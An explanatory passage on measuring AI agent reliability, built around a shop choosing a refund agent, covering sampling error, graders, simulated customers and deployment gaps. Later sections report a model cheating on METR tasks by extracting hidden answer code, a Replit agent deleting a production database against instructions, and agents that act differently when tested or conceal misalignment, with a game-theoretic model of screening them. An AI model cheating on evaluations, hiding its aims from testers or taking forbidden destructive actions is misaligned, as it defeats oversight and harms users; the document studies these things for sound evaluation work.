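Messing's results also suggest that repeats are mostly a waste of money. One experiment compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls to estimate a model's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a 30-question trial, which added questions until they ran out and then varied the wording of the instructions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Even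 if repeats were worthless, using a third as many questions would multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7, so Messing's result is roughly what the formula predicts.

Wang seems to have found the opposite. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging several runs made comparisons much more precise.

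Both can be right because Messing was estimating one model's level of accuracy and Wang was measuring differences between models that had answered the same questions. If the shop's 50 tasks happen to be unusually hard, both of its candidates will score lower, but the difference between them may hardly change. For candidates X and Y on the same tasks, the formula becomes

variance of the difference = Var(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ)/*T* + (*V*ᵣₓ + *V*ᵣᵧ)/(*TK*)

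where Var(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ) = Var(*p*ₓ) + Var(*p*ᵧ) − 2Cov(*p*ₓ, *p*ᵧ). The covariance measures how far the two candidates find the same tasks hard. If Y's success probability is exactly three points below X's on every task, the first part is zero, and enough runs on a few tasks will reveal the difference exactly. Luck doesn't cancel in the same way, because X's lucky runs have nothing to do with Y's. With most of the shared difficulty gone, luck makes up most of the remaining error, and repeats reduce it.

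The table applies the formula to 50 tasks with Miller's evenly spread difficulty. The correlation is between the two candidates' success probabilities.

| What the shop measures | Standard error, 1 run per task | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate's average success | 7.1 points | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Difference, each candidate on its own 50 tasks | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Difference, same tasks, correlation 0.5 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
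| Difference, same tasks, correlation 0.9 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The shop can cut the error to less than a third by giving every candidate the same tasks and running each task more than once. Either change alone helps only a little.

Wang's example is HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models score about 50% on separate sets of that many problems, the difference must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant. Testing both models on the same problems lowers this threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging many runs on separate sets. Doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training. The standard error from the choice of bugs was about a sixth of the standard error from random variation between runs, so averaging 36 runs would make it possible to detect differences about a quarter as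 large.

Wang suggests that the same questions are hard for different models because developers train the models on similar data with similar methods, and expects the largest gains when the two candidates are closely related. This is the case when a company rewrites its agent's instructions and tests whether the new ones help.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about

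*T* = 7.85 × (Var(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ) + (*V*ᵣₓ + *V*ᵣᵧ)/*K*) / *δ*²

With a correlation of 0.9, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,100 tasks at one run each, or 157 at ten runs each. In an example with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 with ten. These figures reflect a small arithmetic error, and the stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8.

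Repeats don't always help comparisons this much. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that luck caused more of the variation in scores than the choice of questions did at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0.3, ran each model five times on the same problems and still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking. Enough runs will make even a trivial difference statistically significant, so the shop should decide before testing how many points would be worth switching for.

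To find the better of two candidates, the shop can give both the same modest set of tasks and run each task many times. It needs more tasks to find out whether the winner meets the 95% bar, because task difficulty no longer cancels out as it does when two candidates are compared on the same tasks.

### Fifty tasks from ten complaints

A shop that needs more tasks could write ten complaints and make five versions of each by changing the names, order numbers and amounts. This produces 50 tasks for little more than the cost of ten, but an agent that misreads the rule about lost receipts will probably fail all five versions of a complaint that depends on it.

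The formula for runs that fail together also applies to tasks from the same source, where *m* is now the number of tasks from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Statisticians call the factor by which the variance grows, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the design effect.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes school maths problems by filling templates with different details. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, using fewer templates and more versions of each, and measured how much an open model's score varied between sets.

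| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | How often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The model attempted the same number of problems in every row, but its score was three and a half times as variable in the last row as in the first. The estimated correlation was about 0.74. With that correlation, the shop's 50 tasks from ten complaints would give about as much precision as 13 unrelated tasks.

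The simple formula predicts that the standard deviation in the last row will be 2.8 times that in the first, which is too low. Qiu drew each set of 100 templates from a limited pool, so each set contained a large share of the pool and the scores in the first row varied unusually little. A version of the formula that accounts for this predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the ratio on problems Qiu had set aside for checking was 3.52.

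The effect is much weaker when tasks from the same source differ more. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from 12 software projects, and the project a bug comes from typically explains only about 3% of the variance in whether an agent fixes it. Even so, 40 bugs from two projects give only about as much precision as 26 bugs picked at random.

A shop can't detect this problem from its ordinary interval, which stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row of the table. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But that method needs many groups. When Qiu used a similar one on sets from ten templates, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated from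 earlier results raised the figure to between 93% and 98% for sets from fewer than 100 templates.

Repeated runs are an extreme case of the same effect, in which each task has *K* identical versions. If *ρ* is *V*ₜ/(*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ), the design effect gives the two-part formula for tasks and runs.

### When the grader is the problem

Adding runs or tasks will not correct a grader that is too strict with everyone, and will only make the shop more confident in the wrong number.

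Messing measured how much the choice of grader matters on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models graded 141 responses from four other models. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular responses added another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated gradings contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings of the instructions, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. Using five wordings and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times the original but reduce the error by only another 5%.

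If the shop only wants to rank its candidates, a grader that is equally strict with all of them does no harm, for the same reason that shared difficulty cancels. The trouble comes when a grader favours one candidate's style. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that this limits a test's measurement reliability, the share of the variation in scores between candidates that is not measurement noise. With one grader and unlimited tasks, the most it can reach is

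variance between candidates / (variance between candidates + variance from grader favouritism)

Anand had nine language models grade answers on a scale from 0 to 5. By convention, a reliability of 0.8 is good enough. With one grader drawn from the panel's six current models, reliability on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, would stay just short of that, at no more than 0.798, however many questions were added. On the other three sets of questions, one current grader could reach 0.8 with enough questions. The limits were lower when the grader was drawn from the full panel of nine, which included a deliberately weak one.

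Asking the grader which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.986. This removed most of the favouritism but introduced an order bias, with a candidate winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The shop can deal with this by showing the grader each pair in both orders.

Caching also nearly spoiled Anand's study. At first, the service that connected the researcher to the graders returned a stored copy of the first grade in 99.8% of cases. Repeated response identifiers in the log revealed the problem.

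## Failures that the test tasks do not contain

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent once on each of a thousand different tasks, and the agent succeeds on 970. The 95% confidence interval is about 96% to 98%, which is above the shop's bar. But in its first month with real customers, the agent handles only 87% of requests correctly. The shop calculated the interval correctly, but the interval applies only to the kind of task the shop had written, and customers sent different kinds of requests.

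The fourth premise of the argument from repetition rules this out by assuming that performance on the test predicts performance in deployment. An agent's test-deployment gap is its average success on the population of tasks the test draws from, minus its average success in deployment. Here the gap is about 10 points.

### What the gap adds to the error

The two-part variance formula describes how far a score strays from the agent's average on the test's own population of tasks. The shop needs to know how far the score is from the average in deployment:

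score − deployment average = (score − test average) + (test average − deployment average)

The first bracket is luck in the choice of tasks and in the runs, which averages out to zero over many tests. The second is the gap, which is the same however often the shop repeats the test. Squaring the sum produces the square of each bracket and a product of the two. The product averages zero because the luck does, which leaves

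expected squared error = gap² + *V*ₜ/*T* + *V*ᵣ/(*TK*)

The typical error is the square root of this. The table uses Miller's evenly spread difficulty, so *V*ₜ is 1/12 and *V*ᵣ is 1/6.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Typical error, no gap | Typical error, 10-point gap | How often the 95% interval contains the deployment average, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points | 11.2 points | 48% |
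| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 10.1 | practically never |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 10.0 | practically never |

Running each of 100 tasks a hundred times instead of once raises the computing bill from $44 to $4,400 but cuts the typical error only from 11.2 points to 10.4. It also makes the interval a worse guide to deployment, because the interval narrows around a value that is wrong for deployment.

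### When the shop only needs a ranking

If every candidate loses 10 points in deployment, the best candidate in the test is still the best in deployment. The ranking can change only when some candidates lose more than others. Psychologists have two formulas for how much repeated testing can help in that case.

Let *R*₁ be the test's measurement reliability with one run per task. If the candidates' true scores have variance *S* and luck adds variance *N*, then *R*₁ = *S*/(*S* + *N*). With *K* runs per task, *N* falls to *N*/*K*, and a little rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

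*R*ₖ = *KR*₁ / (1 + (*K* − 1)*R*₁)

The attenuation formula turns this into validity:

validity = *ρ* × √*R*ₖ

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the candidates' true scores on the test and their success in deployment. Luck adds variation to the observed scores that is unrelated to success in deployment, so it lowers validity, the correlation between observed scores and that success. Removing all the luck raises validity only to *ρ*.

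Suppose *R*₁ is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.6.

| Runs per task | Measurement reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

For a shop choosing among ten candidates to handle a million requests, each extra 0.1 of validity was worth $7,700. At that rate, going from one run to four is worth about $8,700, and all further runs together can add at most $4,900. Better tasks that raised *ρ* from 0.6 to 0.7 would be worth about $6,900 with four runs each.

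Nobody has published *ρ* for refund agents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which correlations between agents' rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so 0.6 is not a pessimistic guess. The paper also compares 20 teams' public and private scores on planning tasks. The public and private rankings were correlated, although private scores averaged 11.3 points lower. On a second kind of task, the 13 results were consistent with any correlation from −0.64 to 0.45.

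### Where the gap comes from

An agent's success rate on real requests can differ from its test score even if it handles each kind of request as well as it did in the test. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of ordinary requests and 55% of those with a lost receipt. If lost receipts make up 10% of the test, the agent scores 91%. If they make up 35% of real requests, it succeeds on 81% of real requests. The shop can correct for the different mix of requests without new runs, by counting the share of each kind in its records and weighting the test results to match. Weighting doesn't help with kinds of request that the test left out.

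Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, sort the changes an agent may meet into new instructions, tasks, environments and domains. In their example, an agent trained on Delta Air Lines' booking site has to cope with the different layout and prices on Frontier Airlines' site. The shop also has to consider who its customers are, what counts as success, and what will change next year.

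| Source of the gap | Example | What a more varied test can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | Customers ask about gift cards, which no task covers | Include any kind found in past records |
| Different wording | A customer writes three words with a typo | Reword the tasks in many ways |
| Different tools and data | The courier's system times out, or a customer has two accounts | Include the faults that someone has thought of |
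| Real customers | A customer gives the wrong order number, then gets angry | Imitate them, or pay people to play them |
| A different standard of success | The payment is right, but the customer had to ask four times | Nothing, if every variant has the same grader |
| Change over time | A new product attracts a new kind of fraud | Nothing until somebody has seen it |

An agent may also react to being tested, which more varied tasks would not prevent.

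### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several of these effects separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve searching the web and working with files, and the airline part of τ-bench.

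Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It also attempted five rewordings of each task, written by a language model in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. In other runs, the researchers made some tool calls fail, or changed the names and formats of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might appear as 2:00 PM.

To measure consistency over the identical runs, they calculated (2*p̂* − 1)² for each task, where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. The measure is 1 for an agent that always gets the same result on a given task and 0 for one that succeeds exactly half the time. It equals 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), so it is run-to-run variance on a different scale. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.36. Estimating the score from five runs inflates it slightly, so B would average about 0.49.

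Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in every run but in different orders. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

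Researchers divided each agent's accuracy under the altered conditions by its accuracy on the original tasks. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the request affected some models much more than others, and the latest models were only modestly better. Identical reruns would have revealed an agent's inconsistency between runs, but they could not have shown that it does worse with certain wordings, because every rerun uses the same words.

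Agents may have done well with broken tools partly because the test was mild. The program chose 20% of calls for a fault but, according to its published outline, then retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues say that they covered only some of the changes agents face in practice.

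After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. This could help with requests that nobody foresaw, since an agent whose confidence is low when it has probably failed can pass the customer to a person. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Their confidence also generally distinguished successes from failures better than older models' did on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA.

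*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested rewording and faults together on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests (5 failures in 160). Success fell to 88.1% (19 failures in 160) when the requests had new wording, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The difference is clear for these tasks, but 20 tasks are a small sample.

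Gupta's comparison of faults is weaker. Agents did worst when a service refused requests for arriving too quickly, succeeding in 93.75% of runs, and best when calls timed out, succeeding in 98.75%. Each fault had 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs. Gupta also advises anyone who sees a 90% benchmark score to expect 70–80% in production, but the study took place entirely in simulation.

### Simulated customers and real people

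In the shop's test, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, which used GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. With most of the general-purpose models as customers, the agent looked better than it did with people.

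The simulated customers were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply their names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, which removes the step the task was supposed to test.

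Better models are not reliably better at playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues also told one model how real people had behaved. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to real people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks. They had run the tasks five times each in simulation and chosen three from each level of success, from zero completions to five. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had completed three times in five.

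The first of these differences is partly a selection effect. If researchers pick tasks because an agent failed them five times, it will have been unlucky on some of them and will do better on those next time with any customer. The same effect should not pull the second group down from 60% to 39%. Across all six levels, the agent averaged 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation. The gap is only about five points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

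The gap also depended on the customer, so a shop that knows its average gap can still be badly wrong about how the agent treats some customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people.

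In both studies, people were playing a role and had no money at stake. Someone who is really owed $200 may behave differently again.

### Errors in the answer key

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 sound tasks, but consistency didn't reliably improve.

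Repeated runs can't reveal a wrong answer key, because the key is equally wrong each time. Suppose an agent handles all 50 tasks perfectly, but the key is wrong on ten of them. The agent scores 80% in every repeat, with a pass^8 and a pass@8 of 80%, like agent A. The shop would conclude that the agent is consistent but can't do a fifth of the work. Before rejecting the agent, someone should read the tasks it failed every time, starting with those that every other candidate also failed.

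An answer key can also be too narrow. OpenAI points out that coding benchmarks often take their tests from open-source projects, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. These tests can therefore reject a different solution that does what the task description asks.

An error in the grading software can affect many tasks. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one after 4,320 runs. τ-bench's grading function resets the database and carries out the reference solution to determine the correct result. It returns the correct grade but leaves the reference solution in the database. Chen's software graded each run again after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

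The success rate was 94.3% under the original grades. When Chen replayed each agent's recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. Agents lost between 24 and 34 points, enough to change which one came first. The benchmark's own software grades agents before the reset, so its published scores don't have this error.

Chen recommends testing the grader on cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing has to fail, and the reference solution has to pass. The shop can run both tests in an afternoon. In Chen's faulty setup, an agent that does nothing would have passed the database check.

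### What counts as success

A grader can work as its designer intended and still measure something other than what the employer wants. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this for software bug fixes. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches (proposed changes to a program) written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they did not know which patches were written by humans and which by agents.

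After adjusting for disagreement among reviewers, METR estimated that the maintainers would have accepted only about half of the agents' passing patches. The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted just 68% of the human patches, all of which had been accepted before. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. That gap is more than ten times the sampling error on a 500-task benchmark, which is about two points.

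Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than the Anthropic models' patches, so changing the standard affected comparisons between models as well as their scores.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer can revise a patch after a review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. Still, a company that buys an agent because it fixes 60% of bugs in a benchmark shouldn't plan on accepting 60% of its patches unread.

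In another evaluation, published in June, METR (2026) showed how much an agent's score can depend on the definition of success. It tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

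| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not settle which row to use. The shop faces a smaller version of the same choice if an agent gets a refund right without checking the customer's identity. It should decide how to grade such runs before it sees which candidate would benefit.

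The person being served can also misjudge the result. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated a third of the conversations that τ-bench's program had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed as successful. Errors in the airline answer key probably explain some of this disagreement, but a customer who was told a refund is coming may also be satisfied when no refund exists. The shop needs both the database check and the customer's opinion, and it should report them separately.

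### Agents that are already at work

Few studies follow the same agent from a test into real work. *AlphaEval* (2026) notes that researchers have given little attention to agents in production, and offers 94 tasks drawn from the requirements of companies that use agents. This should make the requests and the standard of success more realistic, but *AlphaEval* is still a fixed test.

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from a job much like the shop's. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares how successive versions of a support agent performed in the test and with live customers. Versions that failed less often in the test received higher satisfaction scores. A version with GPT-5 beat one with GPT-4.1 in both settings.

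The correlation comes from only about ten versions of one agent. Developers made them one after another, so anything else that improved over the same period could have produced part of the correlation. The developers also used the test scores to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them. As in studies of hiring, the absence of the rejected candidates may make the test look less useful than it is.

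Based on this study, a test built around a shop's own work may rank versions of its agent in roughly the right order. But the study gives no reason to expect an agent that scores 97% on the test to score 97% with customers.

### Spending cheap runs on variety

At 44 cents a run, the shop can test a complaint in ten different wordings, with several simulated customers and an occasional fault in the payment system, instead of repeating it ten times in the same words. The average then covers conditions that identical runs would have missed, and the computing bill hardly changes. Gupta's 1,280 runs cost less than $10 altogether.

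If the results are mixed, though, the shop can't tell whether the wording or luck was responsible, so it should keep two or three identical runs of each task for comparison. However many variations it makes, they include only changes that its staff thought of or a language model generated.

Cheaper testing doesn't always reduce the gap. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports on recurring tests of a data analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. When each question was chosen based on earlier answers, 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, gave a score within 1.03 points of the full score on average. This saves more than half the cost of each test, but the shorter test only estimates the full score, so it doesn't cover failures that are missing from the full set. The saving helps with the fourth premise only if the company spends it on different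 evidence.

Old customer requests are good material for tests. The shop probably has thousands of real complaints in its records, with customers' own wording and the right mix of problems, and it doesn't have to pay $15 to write each one. But only the opening message is easy to replay. If the agent asks for a photograph where the employee asked for an order number, the customer's recorded reply won't answer the agent's question, so a simulated customer has to take over.

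Past decisions are also an imperfect answer key. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, and two refund clerks may similarly disagree about a claim. Old records also don't cover next year's products.

The other option is a staged trial, in which the shop gives the agent a small random share of real requests or has it draft decisions for an employee to approve. These requests come from deployment, so the only remaining gap is whatever changes later. In the example with a 10-point gap, running 100 tasks a hundred times each left a typical error of 10.4 points. At the same 50% average success rate, the share of successes in 23 real requests would be as accurate. If the gap were 2 points, the 10,000 simulated runs would be about as accurate as 200 real requests.

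Real requests cost more than simulated ones because the shop has to pay a supervisor to check each one, or accept the damage when the agent gets it wrong. The shop can therefore use repeated simulated runs to remove the weak candidates before any customer meets them. A trial on real requests can then estimate how far the winner's performance falls below its test score. If later versions have a similar gap, the shop can subtract it from their test scores, though it should measure the gap again after a large change.

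A trial of a thousand requests can miss a rare disaster. If none of them goes seriously wrong, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that testing how the agent handles rewording and how severe its errors are could have revealed the danger beforehand. That is plausible, but they reached this view after the event and did not run those tests on the Replit agent. Limiting what the agent can delete, or how much it can refund without approval, protects the shop even from failures that no test contained.

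Testing also has to continue after launch, because no trial can include next year's changes. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes how developers can evaluate an agent both before and after deployment, to catch declines and adapt to new uses. For the shop, a supervisor could read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time would typically fail in one or two of them. If its success rate fell to 87%, it would fail in six or seven, and the supervisor would probably notice within two weeks.

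## Agents that behave differently when tested

An agent could do better in the shop's test than with real customers if something about the test itself changes its behaviour. This could happen even if the test has the right mix of requests, simulated customers who write like real ones, and a correct answer key. Employers know this problem, because job candidates usually try harder with a supervisor watching than they do on an ordinary afternoon after being hired.

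### What people can do and what they will do

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, the best a worker can do, from typical performance, what the worker does from day to day. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the two among supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by how many items each cashier scanned and how many entries they canceled over normal shifts, and maximum performance by speed and accuracy in short timed sessions. The two were only weakly related, so a timed session poorly predicted who would be fast on a normal shift.

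Their explanation was motivation. In a maximum performance test, people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and can stay focused because the test is short. Nearly everyone tries hard, so the scores mostly reflect ability. On a normal day, performance also depends on how hard people choose to work and how long they keep it up.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson (2007) had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up prices in two online catalogues. The work was so dull that eight other volunteers left early and gave up their reward. Under maximum performance conditions, the students worked harder, and their results depended less on effort and more on knowledge and skill.

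*The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.42 between the typical and maximum performance of the same person. An employer who hires the candidate with the best maximum performance out of ten can therefore expect that person's typical performance to be about 0.65 standard deviations above average, although their maximum performance is 1.54 above. If the 0.42 already allows for measurement error, as such estimates usually do, testing each candidate's maximum performance a thousand times would not raise the correlation.

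### An agent with nothing to gain

Two of the three conditions hardly apply to the refund agent. It doesn't get bored, and the shop gives it the same instructions in the test as in deployment. The remaining condition is knowing that someone is evaluating it, which affects people because they want the job.

A machine can behave differently in a test without wanting anything, for instance when the engineers who designed it had a motive to make it do so. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, software in some of the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them.

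A language model can behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to, because everything it writes depends on the text it receives. For example, a test customer might be called Jane Doe and have order number 12345. If the model's training included many graded exercises with details like these, and rewarded careful identity checks, the model may have learned to check identities more carefully when such details appear.

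The other possibility is that the agent is deliberately hiding an aim its testers would reject, and behaves well in tests so that they will deploy it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Both possibilities produce high test scores and worse behavior in deployment, so testers have to change one condition at a time to tell them apart.

| What the tester does | Expected result if the response is learned | Expected result if the agent is concealing |
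|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cues but tells the agent that the result won't affect whether it is deployed | Little change | Worse behaviour, if the agent believes it |
| Tells the agent about a new sign of a test that never appeared in training | Little change | Better behaviour whenever the sign appears |
| Compares which behaviours differ between tests and real work | A mixture, including harmless habits | Mainly behaviours that would cost it the job |

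None of these results would be conclusive alone. A written plan to pass the test and then act differently would be stronger evidence of concealment, but the lack of one proves little, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it. Removing the cue should fix the problem if the agent has only learned to respond to it, but an agent that is concealing its behavior may respond to any other sign of a test.

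### Catching an agent that conceals

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask whether repeated tests can still catch an agent that may be concealing its misalignment. In their game, an agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. An aligned agent prefers the good action, as the shop does, and a misaligned agent prefers the bad one. The shop can't see which type it has, but assigns probability *π* to the agent being misaligned. For the refund agent, the bad action might be to pay a claim it recognises as false, because a fault in training rewarded it for pleasing customers.

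In deployment, the shop gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. The misaligned agent gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the shop turns the agent down, both get zero. Actions in a test have no payoff, so they matter only because they affect the shop's decision.

If the agent knows which jobs are tests, an aligned agent and a misaligned one both choose the good action in all of them, and the misaligned one switches once the shop deploys it, so the tests are worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore have the shop make its *N* tests look exactly like the real job and erase the agent's memory between them. The agent may understand this arrangement, but it can't tell which job it is doing, so it has to take the good action with the same probability *p* every time.

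Suppose the shop deploys only an agent that passes every test. A misaligned agent that always takes the bad action never gets through. One that always takes the good action gets through and then loses 1. One that mixes the two passes all the tests with probability *p*ᴺ, so its expected payoff is

*p*ᴺ × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*]

This is highest at *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). No matter how many tests there are, *p* stays below *R*/(*R* + 1), because above that level the agent would be better off if the shop turned it down. For example, if *R* is 9, *p* stays below 0.9.

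Repeated testing works well against an agent that behaves well only some of the time. An agent that behaves well with probability 0.9 each time passes ten tests in a row 35% of the time, and 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. A misaligned agent that chooses the probability that best serves its goals will behave well more often as the number of tests grows, but its chance of passing them all still falls.

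| Tests | Best *p* for a misaligned agent with *R* = 9 | Chance that it passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.001% |

Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect. A misaligned agent that passes 50 tests still behaves well 88% of the time in deployment, because it cannot distinguish deployment from further testing.

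The shop breaks even on an agent that behaves well with probability 1/(*G* + 1). If paying a false claim costs 20 times what a correct decision earns, *G* is 0.05 and the shop needs the agent to behave well about 95% of the time. A misaligned agent with an *R* of 9 never behaves that well, so the shop should try to screen it out by requiring a perfect record.

If *G* is 1, the shop breaks even on an agent that behaves well half the time, and a more lenient rule is better. The shop can run a very large number of tests and set the pass mark slightly under 90% good behaviour. A misaligned agent will then behave just well enough to pass, in deployment as well as in the tests, and the shop earns nearly 0.8 per job from it instead of nothing.

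### Keeping to the rule

If the shop commits to its rule in advance, it can get as close as it likes to the best possible result in both cases by running enough tests. Screening also works without commitment, because an agent that has passed enough tests is almost certainly aligned and the shop will want to deploy it.

The shop can discipline misaligned agents only if it commits to acting on the test results. Without that commitment, if misaligned agents behaved well enough to be worth deploying, the shop would want to deploy them whatever the tests showed, and they would then have no reason to behave. With a *G* of 1, they behave well exactly half the time, and the shop only breaks even on them. Without commitment, the shop can't do better than it would by identifying and rejecting every misaligned agent.

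If the shop chooses the number of tests at random, an agent that remembers its earlier jobs can also be unsure whether the current one is real. Suppose the shop picks a number from 0 to 99. The first job then has a 1% chance of being real. A misaligned agent does best to take the bad action immediately, and the shop catches it 99% of the time. But 1% of the time, the shop has to deploy an untested agent.

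A shop worried about misalignment won't want to do that. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests of an agent with perfect memory are useless. After 99 tests, the agent knows that the next job is real, so a misaligned agent will behave perfectly in every test and then take the bad action. Its perfect record gives the shop no more reason to trust it than at the start. Erasing the agent's memory avoids this problem.

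The results depend on the assumption that a misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than behave well. If it would rather behave well than not be deployed, the shop can get good behaviour every time, with or without commitment or erased memories.

The model leaves out honest mistakes, since its aligned agent always takes the good action. The shop's strong agent, which succeeds 97% of the time, would have only a 22% chance of passing all 50 tests. A rule that requires a perfect record should therefore count as failures only actions that an incompetent but well-meaning agent would rarely take, such as paying a claim after noting that it is false.

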